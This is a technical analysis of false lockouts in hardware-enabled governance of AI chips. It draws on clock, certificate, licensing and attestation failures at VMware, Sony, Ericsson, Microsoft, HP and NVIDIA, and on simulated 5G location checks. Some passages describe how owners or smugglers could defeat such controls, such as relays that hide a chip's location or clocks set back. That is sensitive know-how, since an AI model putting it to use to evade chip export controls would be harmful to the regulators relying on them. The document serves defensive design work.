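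A chip whose clock is wrong can also reject the time server's certificate. If the clock has reset to the year 2000 and the certificate is valid from 2023, the chip treats the certificate as not yet valid and rejects the one message that could correct its clock. Designers can prevent this by having the chip skip the date check for this certificate, or by building the server's public key into the chip.

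A chip can enforce a seven-day permission without knowing the date. It can send a nonce, receive a signed answer, and count clock cycles from the moment it sent the nonce. The count needs a steady oscillator, but a GPU's main clock speeds up and slows down with workload and temperature. If the firmware converts cycles to time at 1.5 GHz and the chip runs at 1.98 GHz, a 30-day permission ends after 22.7 days. The count also stops when the chip loses power, unless a battery keeps it going.

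Correcting a clock can cause a lockout too. Suppose a clock is four minutes fast, a permission begins at 12:04 by that clock, and the firmware then sets the clock back to 12:00. The permission's age is now minus four minutes. If the firmware stores that age as an unsigned 32-bit number of seconds, the stored value is about 136 years, so the permission appears to have expired and the chip stops.

To guard against owners who set the clock back, the chip can store the latest signed time it has received and reject anything earlier. This would also catch a clock that has reset to 2000. But if the server once signed a date in 2036 by mistake, the chip would reject every correct time for the next ten years, and if the stored time were in write-once memory, nobody could undo the error. The chip should therefore reject a signed time that is much later than its own count of elapsed time implies. A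 chip that has spent a year in a warehouse would need an exception, perhaps a second signature from the authority.

### Products that failed on a particular date

VMware's ESX software lets one physical server run many virtual machines. On 12 August 2008, virtual machines would not start on servers running Update 2 of ESX 3.5 or the related ESXi 3.5. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the failure to a build timeout, code that makes a version expire, which had mistakenly been left enabled in the release. In a letter quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008), VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, explained that the product's license expired when a server's clock reached midnight. Administrators found a log message saying that the product had expired and advising them to check the server's date, which was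 correct.

eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008) reported that virtual machines that were already running kept running, though administrators could not move them to another server. A month later, Ferguson (2008) wrote in *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* that the running machines had shut down. The earlier account is probably right, since VMware's notice lists only failures to start and to move. If so, the timing of the check gave customers some protection, because a server that nobody restarted kept working. Ferguson adds that it was unclear how many customers had problems.

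VMware withdrew the download and aimed to release an emergency patch by 6 p.m. that day. It reissued the full update on 14 August, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *VMwares Updates Cause Problems CEO Apologizes* (2008). In the meantime, customers could turn off network time and set the server's date back to 10 August. This worked, but VMware warned of serious side effects for databases, mail servers and anything else that took its time from the server.

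A regulator could not let owners of locked AI chips use this remedy. If they could set the clock back after a false lockout, they could also do it after a correct one and run the chips forever on an expired license. In its notice, VMware also addressed whether it could open a licensing backdoor within the hour as a critical measure, and wrote, "There is no licensing backdoor in our code." A regulator would want to be able to say the same, so it needs another way to release the chips and has to prepare it in advance.

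VMware blamed a gap in its regression testing, which checks whether a new version has broken anything. Ferguson reports that by September the company had removed timeout code from all maintenance releases of its enterprise products. Removing the code is a better remedy than more careful testing alone, because a release without expiry code cannot expire by accident. A chip with time-limited licenses needs some expiry code, but its firmware can be built without an expiry date of its own.

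On 1 March 2010, the internal clock in every Sony PlayStation 3 model except the new slim one moved to 29 February, because it treated 2010 as a leap year. The fault kept millions of owners off Sony's online network, according to Marketing Week's *Sony resolves PlayStation millennium-bug complaint* (2010). PlayStation.Blog's *PSN Error Update* (2010) explained that the date on some consoles could reset to 1 January 2000 and that games failed with an error about trophies, the awards that players collect. It also advised owners of the older models not to use them at all. Sony's European blog added that some customers could not play rented videos even though the rentals had not expired. This was a false lockout, since those customers still had permission to watch the videos.

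A clock can make this mistake because of how it stores the year. Many clock chips use binary-coded decimal, which gives each decimal digit its own four bits, so the year 10 is stored as 0001 0000. A system that reads those bits as an ordinary binary number gets 16, which is divisible by four, so it treats 2010 as a leap year. The misreading is harmless from 2000 to 2009 because single digits look the same in both systems. Whether or not this happened in the PlayStation, a bug of this kind could produce no symptoms for up to ten years.

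The fault cleared when the consoles' clocks changed from 29 February to 1 March (GMT), according to PlayStation.Blog's *PlayStation Network Service Restored* (2010). The consoles needed no software update to recover, although some owners had to correct the displayed time. A chip that erased its keys in response to the impossible date would not have recovered the next day.

### Certificates that expire inside devices

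A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to its owner's name and has a start date and an end date. The end date limits the damage if somebody steals the private key unnoticed. It also creates a deadline for every device that contains the certificate and enforces its dates.

At 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, customers of the British mobile operator O2 and of smaller operators using its network lost 2G, 3G and 4G data services, according to Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage*. The fault was in two versions of the software for Ericsson's SGSN-MME, equipment that tracks phones and sets up their data connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) confirms that the two versions had caused disturbances in several countries. *Ericsson sorry for software glitch that hits mobile services* (Sandle, 2018) reports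 that millions of smartphone users in Britain, Japan and elsewhere lost internet access.

Ericsson's first analysis identified an expired certificate in the installed software as the main issue, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks*. Being in different countries did not protect the operators, because they had all installed software with the same expiry date.

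bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* reports that engineers needed most of the day to track down the problem. It also relays unconfirmed reports from engineers that the expired certificate blocked remote administration, so technicians had to visit each system. Any design whose repair channel depends on the certificate that needs repair carries this risk. For example, a chip that requires a valid certificate before it accepts new firmware could not accept the firmware that replaces an expired certificate.

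Expired certificates also disrupted Cisco's vEdge routers in May 2023 and Google's second-generation Chromecast TV streaming devices in March 2025. Both companies had set the expiry dates years earlier.

### Why PCs kept starting in 2026

A much larger expiry passed quietly in 2026. Secure Boot, a PC feature, checks that a trusted source has signed the start-up software before Windows or another operating system loads. The PC won't start software whose signature it doesn't recognize, so the feature is quite similar to a chip lock. Its most widespread root certificates, which Microsoft issued in 2011, are in the firmware of nearly every PC. Notebookcheck lists three expiry dates: 24 June 2026 for the certificate that authorizes changes to the list of trusted keys, 27 June for the one for third-party software, and 19 October for the one that signs the Windows boot loader.

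PCs that had not received the replacement certificates kept starting, as Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said in February they would. On 27 June, a Debian Linux developer wrote that there had apparently been no disaster (Steve (2026), in *It's dead, Jim!*), but that was very early to judge. Better evidence came on 24 October, after the last expiry date, when Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported that these PCs were still starting.

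They kept starting because the firmware does not enforce the dates. *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (Steve, 2026) had explained in May that, under the specification, firmware should check only the signatures, though buggy firmware might behave differently. The reference code on which many manufacturers base their firmware turns off the time check with an explicit flag. A note in the copy kept by QEMU, an open-source project that emulates computers, explains that this is because firmware has no reliable clock early in start-up.

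In 2015, David Woodhouse, then at Intel, asked the developers of the cryptographic library OpenSSL for a way to disable time checks. He argued that nobody wants an operating system that will not start after a built-in date, even if its clock is perfectly reliable. Hollebeek (2015), in *Allow certificate time checks to be disabled*, replied that trusted timestamps were a better solution than ignoring dates. A trusted timestamp server can countersign the software to show that the developer's certificate was valid at the time of signing, and the software then stays valid after the certificate expires.

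Hollebeek's method suits chip locks because the chip doesn't need today's date. It only has to compare two dates that others have signed, the timestamp and the certificate's expiry date. A thief who stole an old signing key could not use it after the certificate expired without also getting the timestamp server to sign a false date. However, the method adds another authority whose keys and servers have to keep working. Petrie's simpler approach is to hardwire the authorizer's public key into the security block's circuit. Without a certificate, the key has no expiry date, but nobody can replace it during the chip's life.

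A chip still needs a clock if its license has an end date. Secure Boot can ignore dates because it only checks who signed the software, but a chip that ignored the end date of a 30-day license could not enforce the 30-day limit.

Microsoft (2026) explained at the end of June that, after the expiry, a PC with only the old certificates can't receive new protections for its start-up process, so it gradually becomes less secure. By then the company had paused or blocked the certificate update on some models because of known faults or firmware limitations. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) describes virtual machines on which the update failed, in some cases with a write-protection error.

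Replacing the certificates has probably locked out more people than their expiry did. Some new PCs trust only the new certificates and refuse to start older software, which was already causing problems in May, according to Steve. The usual rule of thumb is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which here would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing third-party software with them in October 2025, eight months before the deadline. Linux developers got around the problem by signing the same boot loader with both the old and new keys, so it starts on either kind of machine. A regulator that changes its signing key could do the same with licenses, provided the chip accepts a license when either signature is valid.

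Firmware updates caused trouble in the same months. From April, a faulty update put some HP computers into a loop in which BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, required its recovery key at every start, according to Windows Central's *A recent HP laptop BIOS bug is leaving high-end Windows 11 PCs*. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) reports that HP's advisory covers all its commercial notebooks and desktops and its workstations with recent versions of Windows 11, and warns that the new certificates may fail to install on affected machines. Although an expired certificate did not cause the loop, replacing certificates can require firmware updates too.

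Missing Microsoft's next deadline may have worse consequences. Supported Windows devices that update directly from Microsoft may lose access to Windows Update if they don't have certain security updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026). Most of them would also get the missing updates through Windows Update.

### Limiting a license by date, elapsed time or computation

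A license can end on a calendar date, after a set time, or after a set amount of computation. The choice determines which clock the chip has to rely on, and so which faults can stop it.

| Limit | What the chip must trust | Typical false lockout | Typical missed lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | A clock that keeps the date through power cuts | The clock jumps ahead | The clock resets to an old date |
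| Elapsed time | A steady oscillator, and a count that survives power cuts | A power cut erases the count, or the firmware assumes too slow a clock rate | The count pauses while the chip is off |
| Amount of computation | A usage counter, but no clock | Heavy use or a restart exhausts the allowance before renewal | A lightly used chip keeps its allowance for months |

Petrie's embedded off-switch uses the last of these limits. Each license is issued for a fresh nonce and allows a set number of operations, so a leap-year error or a dead clock battery cannot stop the chip. The number of days a license lasts can only be estimated, because it depends on how quickly the chip uses its allowance. An allowance for six days of continuous work would last two months on a chip that works a tenth of the time.

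This is mostly an advantage for a regulator that wants to limit the training of dangerous models, since an idle chip trains nothing. It is awkward for a treaty that requires all chips to stop on a certain day. It is also harder for owners, who have to monitor the allowance instead of putting the renewal date in a calendar.

Petrie's earlier firmware design counts clock cycles, which pass whether or not the chip does useful work, so it measures time with a clock whose speed varies. This is harmless as long as the license and the counter both use cycles, but it can cause a false lockout when somebody converts cycles into days. Petrie's sample license lasts 7.7 days at 1.5 GHz. An owner who expected that duration and renewed once a week would lose more than a day's work every week on a chip running at 1.98 GHz.

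A designer who can choose how a chip's permission expires should probably start with a limit on computation, add a limit on elapsed time if an idle chip must not keep its permission indefinitely, and use a calendar date only where a law or treaty specifies one.

### A fleet that renews at midnight

Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips whose licenses all expire at the same midnight, 30 days after the chips last set their clocks. If the clocks all run 0.01% fast, they gain 4.32 minutes over the 30 days (43,200 minutes) and show midnight when the true time is about 23:55:41.

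If the operator delivers the new licenses at true midnight, with no margin, all 100,000 chips stop for 4 minutes and 19 seconds. That alone wastes 7,200 chip-hours. If the chips were working together on a training run that saves its progress once an hour, the run would also lose half an hour of work on average, or another 50,000 chip-hours. Then all the chips need a license at once. A service that can handle 500 a second would take 200 seconds to reach the last one. (Spreading the expiry dates over the month would avoid the rush.)

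Now suppose the operator loads each new license three days early and the chip keeps it in reserve. The old license still ends 4.3 minutes too soon, but the new one takes over at once, so the clock error doesn't cause a lockout. This works even if the new license starts at midnight, because the chip checks both licenses against the same fast clock.

A five-minute margin would have covered the drift in this example for only the first month. If the chips never corrected their clocks, the error would reach 8.6 minutes after 60 days and 4.4 hours after five years. Each renewal should therefore include a fresh signed time.

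The main reason for a longer margin is that renewal itself may fail, so the margin has to cover the clock error plus the time the authority needs to repair its service. O2's engineers spent most of a day finding their fault, and VMware took until the third day to reissue its update, so three days would be a reasonable minimum. A longer margin also makes it slower to stop a chip, since one that renews its 30-day license three days early then has up to 33 days of permission left.

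A margin does not help if the clock jumps. If a bug moved every chip's date forward by a year, the old and new licenses would both appear to have expired, and the whole fleet would stop at once. A chip that finds two licenses expired at the same moment should treat its clock as possibly wrong and request a signed time.

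## Checking the license logic and the services behind it

A chip with working counters and a correct clock can still lock out an honest owner. The firmware may misread the license, the regulator may have issued it incorrectly, or it may never arrive. A bug in any of the four tests in Petrie's firmware design would cause such a lockout.

### How a valid license fails a test

The device ID in the license must match the ID on the chip. The regulator gets that ID from the owner, who reads it off the chip, so it passes through several programs before it comes back in a license. If one of those programs drops the leading zeros from IDs written in hexadecimal (base 16), about one chip in 16 gets a license it cannot use. A few check digits at the end of the ID, like those in a bank account number, would let the regulator's software catch the error before signing the license.

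The ID can also change. NVIDIA had this problem in 2021 with the licensing of its virtual GPU software, which shares a physical GPU among several virtual machines. The software identified a machine by the hardware addresses of its network adapters. A restart could change those addresses, for example if the machine requested a license before its network connections were ready. The graphics driver then treated the machine as new and discarded its offline license, according to NVIDIA. A chip lock should take the ID from fuses that the maker sets at the factory. It should also keep any license it refuses, because it may have refused a valid license by mistake.

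The allowance test rules out negative amounts, but Petrie leaves the upper limit to the firmware's developers. Suppose they choose 30 days at 1.98 GHz, or about 5.1 × 10^15 cycles. If the regulator later moves to 60-day licenses to save fuse bits, every chip with that firmware will refuse them. An allowance of zero passes the test because it isn't negative, so the chip would accept the license and use up an ID without gaining any computation. The regulator's software should apply the same limits as the chip before it signs a license.

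A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that the regulator signed. If an email program changes the line endings in a license file, the signature no longer matches. Other bugs invalidate only some licenses. In ECDSA, the signature scheme in Petrie's main off-switch design, a signature consists of two numbers, typically 32 bytes each, and about one such number in 256 begins with a zero byte. If the regulator's software omits that byte but the chip requires it, about one license in 128 fails. A test of 50 licenses would miss the bug about two times in three. In the firmware design, a replacement license would usually work, so the fault would look random. A chip with 10,000 security blocks, each needing its own signature, would receive about 78 bad licenses at every renewal.

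Petrie's chip records a license ID as used only after the license has passed all four tests. If the firmware recorded the ID before checking the signature, anyone able to send files to the chip could use up its IDs with forged licenses.

### One wrong license number

To prevent reuse, the chip stores the largest license ID it has used and accepts only larger ones. This takes very little memory, but a license becomes unusable once the chip has used one with a larger ID, and a single mistaken ID can lock the chip permanently.

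In this example, a chip has 8-bit license IDs, which run from 0 to 255, and has already used license 40. The table shows what happens to the next five licenses under Petrie's rule, and under the same rule with a cap that also refuses any ID more than 16 above the last one used.

| License that arrives | Petrie's rule | Largest ID used | Rule with a cap of 16 | Largest ID used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
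| 41 | Accepts | 41 | Accepts | 41 |
| 43 | Accepts | 43 | Accepts | 43 |
| 42 (delayed) | Refuses | 43 | Refuses | 43 |
| 255 (issued by mistake) | Accepts | 255 | Refuses | 43 |
| 44 | Refuses | 255 | Accepts | 44 |

License 42 was genuine and unused, so the owner loses 7.7 days of work when the chip refuses it, assuming the license was the size of Petrie's sample license and the chip runs at 1.5 GHz. The same loss can occur when both licenses are already on the chip, if the firmware tries 43 first. Firmware that always tries the lowest unused ID avoids this second case.

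License 255 does far more damage. Its signature is genuine and its ID is larger than 43, so the chip accepts it. No 8-bit ID is larger than 255, so the chip then rejects every later license. If the record is in memory that nobody can reset, the lockout is permanent.

Wider IDs don't remove the danger, because a 64-bit ID also has a largest value, and software can produce it quite easily. Programmers often use −1 to mean "no number yet", and −1 in an unsigned field becomes the largest number the field can hold. Some H100s reported the largest unsigned 64-bit number as their count of memory errors. The regulator can recover from a mistake that produces a smaller number. If its software put the date 20270131 where a serial number belonged, the regulator could number that chip's later licenses from 20,270,132 upward, as long as somebody worked out why the chip was rejecting licenses.

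The cap is a simple fix, but it requires a separate series of IDs for each chip, since the numbers for any one chip would jump by thousands if the whole fleet shared a series. The cap itself can also cause a lockout. If a chip spends half a year in a warehouse while the regulator issues it a license every week, the next license will be 26 numbers ahead and the chip will reject it. The regulator can then issue a license with a lower number, but it has to know which numbers the chip will accept, so the chip's error message should include the largest ID it has used.

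Integer overflow can break the cap check. If the firmware adds 16 to a stored ID of 250, the 8-bit sum wraps around to 10, and no ID can be both above 250 and at most 10. The firmware can avoid this by first checking that the new ID is larger than the stored one, then checking that the difference is at most 16.

If the chip records used licenses in fuses, each ID could have its own fuse. Licenses could then arrive in any order, and a mistaken license 255 would use up only fuse 255. A chip with secure, rewritable memory could instead use a sliding window, as the internet security protocol IPsec does to reject repeated packets. The chip would store the largest used ID and which of the 64 IDs below it have been used. It could then accept late licenses within that window, but a mistaken license 255 would still cause a lockout without the cap.

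The main design for the embedded off-switch has no license IDs, because each license is issued for a random number that a security block has just generated. If the block generated a new number for every request, an owner who asked again before a license arrived would make that license useless. The block should therefore keep the same number until it receives a valid license. The circuit that carries licenses to the blocks also needs thorough testing, because a routing error could deliver licenses to the wrong blocks and stop the whole chip. Petrie sets less demanding security requirements for this circuit because the blocks' security doesn't depend on anything outside them. That is reasonable for keeping attackers out, but it doesn't prevent routing errors.

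### Safeguards that can stop honest owners

Petrie's consistency check doesn't show which of two usage meters is wrong. If one is permanently faulty, the chip will discard every license it receives, effectively locking the owner out permanently.

Deducting the higher of the two readings would be gentler than the consistency check. If one meter ran slow, whether from an attack or a fault, the chip would deduct the other meter's reading. But this method would miss an attacker who slowed both meters by different amounts, which the consistency check would catch. It also wouldn't help if a faulty meter jumped to a huge number, because deducting that number would use up the allowance. With three meters, the chip could use the middle reading and ignore the jump.

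In the firmware design, the chip maker can replace the regulator's public key with an update. Petrie prefers a hardwired key for the off-switch because nobody can then write the wrong key to the chip after manufacture. However, the regulator then can't replace a lost private key or cancel a stolen one. Hardwiring a second public key, whose private key another institution keeps offline, would let the regulator recover from a loss, but it would also add a second private key that could be stolen.

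Besides backups, Petrie recommends certified hardware for storing the keys and strict physical access controls. More backups make loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose three sites each hold a complete, usable key, and each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being robbed during the chips' life, all independent. The chance of losing all three copies is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3%.

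Petrie also proposes a quorum, in which several parties must cooperate to use the keys. If any two of the three sites can issue a license, the chance of losing the ability to issue licenses is about 0.03%, and the chance of thieves gaining it is the same. Requiring all three would be a mistake for an honest owner, because one destroyed site or one party refusing to sign could stop every chip. Backups don't help if the authorizer closes down, for example because a treaty has lapsed. In the firmware design, a regulator could sign a large final license for each chip in advance and leave it with a trustee. The off-switch doesn't allow this, because each license is a signed answer to a random number that hasn't been generated yet.

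If the chips' current licenses expire before a cut network is restored, Petrie's fallback is to use satellite links or physically transport storage devices. The data is small enough to carry by hand. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would send out roughly a gigabyte.

These remedies work only while the power stays on. Because a restart clears every block's allowance and makes the block generate a new random number, the owner cannot keep spare licenses. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, the chips will stay locked after the power returns until someone carries the new numbers to the authorizer and brings back the answers. If the power fails again during the trip, those answers will be useless. Petrie's firmware design works much better in an outage because a chip can start from a spare license in its own memory.

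### Telling a device bug from an issuer's error or an outage

When a chip stops for lack of a license, its owner may not be able to tell why, but the repair depends on the cause.

| Where the fault is | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The firmware misreads a valid signature | The maker corrects the firmware, and a locked chip has to be able to install it |
| Issuer | The regulator signs a license with the wrong ID, or refuses an authorized owner | The regulator corrects its records and issues a new license |
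| Service | The license server is down, or a cable is cut | The operator restores the service or delivers licenses another way, and the chip needs no change |

The chip's error message should identify the failed test and include the values it compared. If the message were only "No valid license," the owner, the maker and the regulator would each have to check their own systems.

In August 2007, an issuer error at Microsoft caused Windows Genuine Advantage, its system for detecting pirated copies of Windows, to reject genuine copies of Windows Vista. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, somebody accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers, which had not yet received an upgrade for stronger encryption of product keys. Microsoft rolled back the change, which fixed activation (the initial registration of a copy) in under 30 minutes, but validation (the check that a copy is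 genuine) kept failing. Microsoft had expected the rollback to fix both and lacked the monitoring to notice that it hadn't.

The validation failures lasted nearly 20 hours, from about 3:30 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday to about 11:15 the next morning. Microsoft's *update on validation issues* reported fewer than 12,000 affected systems. These systems lost some Windows features, including the Aero desktop design and optional updates, but kept running and still received security updates. Repairing the servers did not restore the lost features, so in *Validation Issue Fix* (2007) Microsoft told customers to validate again on its website and then restart.

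Microsoft had designed the system to fail open, so that every copy would pass if the servers were down. This gave no protection because the servers were running but returning wrong results. A commenter on Microsoft's blog reasonably asked why the company had not disconnected them during the repair, which would have let everyone pass.

Disconnecting the servers would not help with a chip lock that fails closed, because the chip would still need a license. But the lock can prevent a wrong refusal from doing immediate harm by letting a chip whose renewal fails keep using its existing allowance. In one case involving NVIDIA's virtual GPU licensing, a license server that customers had moved to a new installation failed to renew the licenses it had issued before the move, but those licenses stayed active, according to NVIDIA.

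HP's failure in 2025 was in the device. HP puts identification chips in its toner cartridges so its printers can recognize them, and uses firmware to block cheaper cartridges from other companies. On 4 March it released firmware version 20250209 for the LaserJet M232 to M237 models, according to TechRadar's *Now HP printers are being bricked following firmware update*. Some of these printers then rejected HP's own cartridges and would not print. HP said the fault affected "a limited number" of printers, without giving a figure.

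The owners could not return to the old firmware because HP does not provide for downgrades, as heise online's *HP: Firmware update paralyzes printer* reported. They had to wait for a corrected version, which arrived on 11 March. When one owner installed it with HP's downloadable update tool, the tool reported success but the error remained. Only an update through the printer's own web page cleared it.

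Petrie's firmware design would put chip owners in the same position. It blocks older firmware because older versions have no license check. If a new version rejected valid licenses, the maker would have to write, sign and distribute a newer one before any affected chip could work again.

### License failures on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs

NVIDIA's virtual GPU licensing is a commercial system, not a governance feature, but it does stop data-center GPUs from doing useful work. A virtual machine without a license starts at full speed. According to NVIDIA, its performance drops after 20 minutes, and CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on its GPUs, stops working after 24 hours. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says these restrictions end when the machine gets a license.

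The system has refused paying customers for a variety of reasons:

- The 2019.05 version of the license server had a fault that prevented virtual machines from obtaining or renewing licenses, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU License Server Release Notes*.
- Version 18.0 of the driver introduced stronger licensing security. License servers at version 3.3 or earlier cannot license machines that use it, as NVIDIA's *Delegated License Service Release Notes* warns. In the Windows case, too, the two sides of an encryption upgrade had got out of step.
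- A machine that takes a lease on the last day of a customer's entitlement may fail to renew it. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* recommends taking the lease at least a day earlier, so that it passes smoothly to the next entitlement.
- A machine that loses power without shutting down properly can leave its license checked out for seven days. If this happens often, the server runs out of licenses, according to NVIDIA (2025).

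None of these was an outage. The status page for NVIDIA's cloud licensing service showed 100.0% uptime over the 90 days to 19 April 2025 (NVIDIA (2025)), but an owner running their own outdated license server could have been locked out the whole time. If a regulator promised only high uptime for its license server, that promise would not cover most of the failures on this list.

### GPUs that fail attestation

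Confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's operator, sets stricter conditions for starting work. In a process called attestation, the GPU first signs measurements of its hardware and firmware, and a verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. In the full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, according to NVIDIA (2025).

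The clearest false refusal of this kind resulted from a repair. On some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA permanently turns off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, so that customers don't have to return the chip. The repair changes the chip's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation can fail on a working GPU that nobody has attacked. NVIDIA recommends a newer driver and suggests that customers cite its advisory when explaining the failure to their security teams. The advisory does not give the number of GPUs affected. If a governance feature responded to the same mismatch by erasing the chip's keys, installing a newer driver would not restore them.

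Issuer errors occur here too. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective H200 buyer pointed to a report that NVIDIA's reference service had no file for one version of that GPU's firmware. Without the file, the verifier would have had nothing to compare the measurements with. NVIDIA could fix such a gap by publishing the file, without changing the GPUs.

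A change in the issuer's rules can have the same effect on an unchanged machine. In December 2024, NVIDIA's attestation service stopped accepting pre-release drivers unless the customer's software explicitly requested this, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The company later announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025 (NVIDIA). Both changes had sensible reasons, but either could have broken a working setup for a customer who missed the announcement.

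On-site verification may still need a network connection. According to Intel, its attestation service has a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an NVIDIA product for isolated sites that keeps copies of this data on the customer's premises. The copies have to be recent, or the site may accept firmware that NVIDIA has since revoked.

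Public records do not show an outage of NVIDIA's own attestation service that kept GPUs from working. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History* (2026), which copies NVIDIA's status reports, lists 14 incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, totaling almost 71 hours of disruption. It does not list the attestation services among those affected. Smaller faults may have gone unreported.

The best-measured outage involved an Intel component on a server belonging to Phala, a cloud provider. On 29 August 2025, the program that produces signed evidence for confidential virtual machines failed. For 201 minutes, no new confidential machine could start on that server, and those already running could not obtain attestation. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) shows that a customer alerted the company 71 minutes after the failure began. Restarting the program fixed the fault,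 but Phala's engineers needed most of the 201 minutes to find out which program to restart.

NVIDIA explains that attestation is typically a one-time step at start-up, so an outage of the attestation service mainly affects machines that are starting or restarting. According to Google Cloud, the GPU has to be set to ready again after every reboot, and the user can do this by hand if attestation is unavailable. A governance feature could not let owners bypass attestation this way, because smugglers would do it too.

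## Setting limits on false rejections from location and tamper checks

Location and tamper checks measure something physical, such as the travel time of a signal or the temperature inside an enclosure, and measurements of the same authorized chip vary from one check to the next. Measurements of a smuggled chip vary too, and the two ranges usually overlap, so some authorized chips will fail wherever the designer puts the cut-off. Careful engineers can't eliminate these failures the way they can, at least in principle, remove every bug from a counter, a clock or a license check.

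Even a very low false-rejection rate per check can be far too high for a large cluster. A chip that the regulator checks every hour goes through 8,760 checks a year, and a large cluster may contain 100,000 such chips, for a total of 876 million checks a year.

### Why honest chips look too far away

In a location check, network delays can make an honest chip look too far away, but never too close, so the regulator has to accept fairly slow replies. A smuggler can exploit this by installing a relay at the approved site that forwards the regulator's message by fibre to the chip abroad and sends back the chip's genuine answer. Each extra millisecond the regulator allows for a reply lets the chip be about 100 kilometres farther from the relay.

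*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulates this trade-off for chips that reply by 5G radio. The design puts the radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock in the same package as the GPU, so the messages never pass through the owner's computers. A licensed carrier runs a private 5G cell at each approved site. A verifier sends challenges through that cell at random times and measures how long each reply takes.

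In their simulation, Rajaraman and colleagues compared an ordinary 5G service with a faster profile modeled on 5G's low-latency service for uses such as remote surgery. For each, they simulated 20 cells, each with one honest chip, and checked every chip 1,000 times. They set the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the honest reply times, so about one honest reply in 1,000 would be too slow.

| | Ordinary 5G | Fast profile |
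|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median honest reply | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Cut-off | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Estimated relay that fits in the slack | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Shortest tested relay that failed every check | 2,000 km | 300 km |
| Honest chips disabled if one miss erases the key | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The slack is the gap between the cut-off and the fastest honest reply. On ordinary 5G it comes mostly from the radio schedule. A chip may transmit only in certain time slots, which come round every 10 milliseconds, and a message that arrives a little late often catches the same slot anyway. A 750-kilometre relay therefore added less than a millisecond to the median. The fast profile has a slot every 1.25 milliseconds and hides much less. (The 3,928-kilometre estimate assumes that every relayed reply is as quick as the fastest honest one, which is why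 relays of 2,000 kilometres already failed.)

The last row applies the rule from PowerCATS, an earlier design that times signals over the power line. PowerCATS overwrites the chip's key after a failed check, so the chip can never again decrypt its start-up code. Under this rule, about half the honest chips would have been permanently disabled within 1,000 checks, which is six weeks if the verifier checks hourly.

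This is roughly the result to expect if the checks are independent. If each check passes with probability 0.999, a chip passes all 1,000 with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The other 63%, or 12 to 13 chips out of 20, would fail at least once. The simulated counts are a little lower. That could be chance, or the misses may have clustered in a few cells, although Rajaraman and colleagues saw no clustering and no honest chip missed more than four times.

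The faster radio did not reduce false lockouts, because a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile rejects one legitimate reply in 1,000 at any network speed. Better timing makes smuggling harder to hide, but only a looser cut-off or a more lenient rule reduces false lockouts. If the erasure rule stays, limiting false lockouts to 1% of chips over five years of hourly checks would require a false-rejection rate of about one in 4.4 million.

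### Leases and the nine-miss test

Rajaraman and colleagues replace erasure with leases. Each time a chip passes a check, it receives a signed lease with an expiry time. If it fails, it gets no new lease and halts when the current one expires. It keeps its keys and resumes once it passes a check. When they applied this rule to the same simulated replies, no honest chip stopped for more than one round of checks.

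With a lease alone, a smuggled chip behind a short relay could keep computing most of the time. On the fast profile, a 150-kilometre relay failed only 27% of checks. The verifier also counts misses and flags any chip with nine or more in its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip averages one miss per 1,000 checks, and if misses are independent, the chance of nine or more is about one in a million. The test flagged none of the 20 honest chips. It flagged 14 of 20 chips behind a 50-kilometre relay and all 20 at 100 kilometres, where the median chip took 374 checks to reach nine misses.

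In a fleet of 100,000 chips with hourly checks, that one-in-a-million chance gives about one false flag a year, or somewhat more because the window rolls forward with every check. But the number of false flags depends heavily on the miss rate. If honest chips missed two checks in 1,000 instead of one, the chance would rise to about 1 in 4,200, and the verifier would flag around 200 honest chips a year.

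The experiment does not show what the miss rate would be in practice. Rajaraman and colleagues fitted the cut-off to the same 20,000 replies they then tested, so about 20 replies had to exceed it however the network behaved. A working verifier would have to set the cut-off from past replies and apply it to future ones. They also applied the leases and the nine-miss test to recorded reply times rather than simulating a working lock. Each simulated cell carried traffic from only one chip, which had a clear line of sight to the antenna, whereas a real cell might serve thousands. The simulator also lacks two features of the fast service that should shorten reply times, so real cells could perform better or worse than the simulated ones.

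A change in the network could cause more false rejections than everyday noise. The cut-off has to include the known delay between the verifier and the cell, and each kilometre of fibre between them adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip. If the carrier rerouted traffic after a cable break and the new path was 260 kilometres longer, practically every honest reply from the site would arrive after the old cut-off. The timing data for the whole site would then look like that of a smuggler's 260-kilometre relay.

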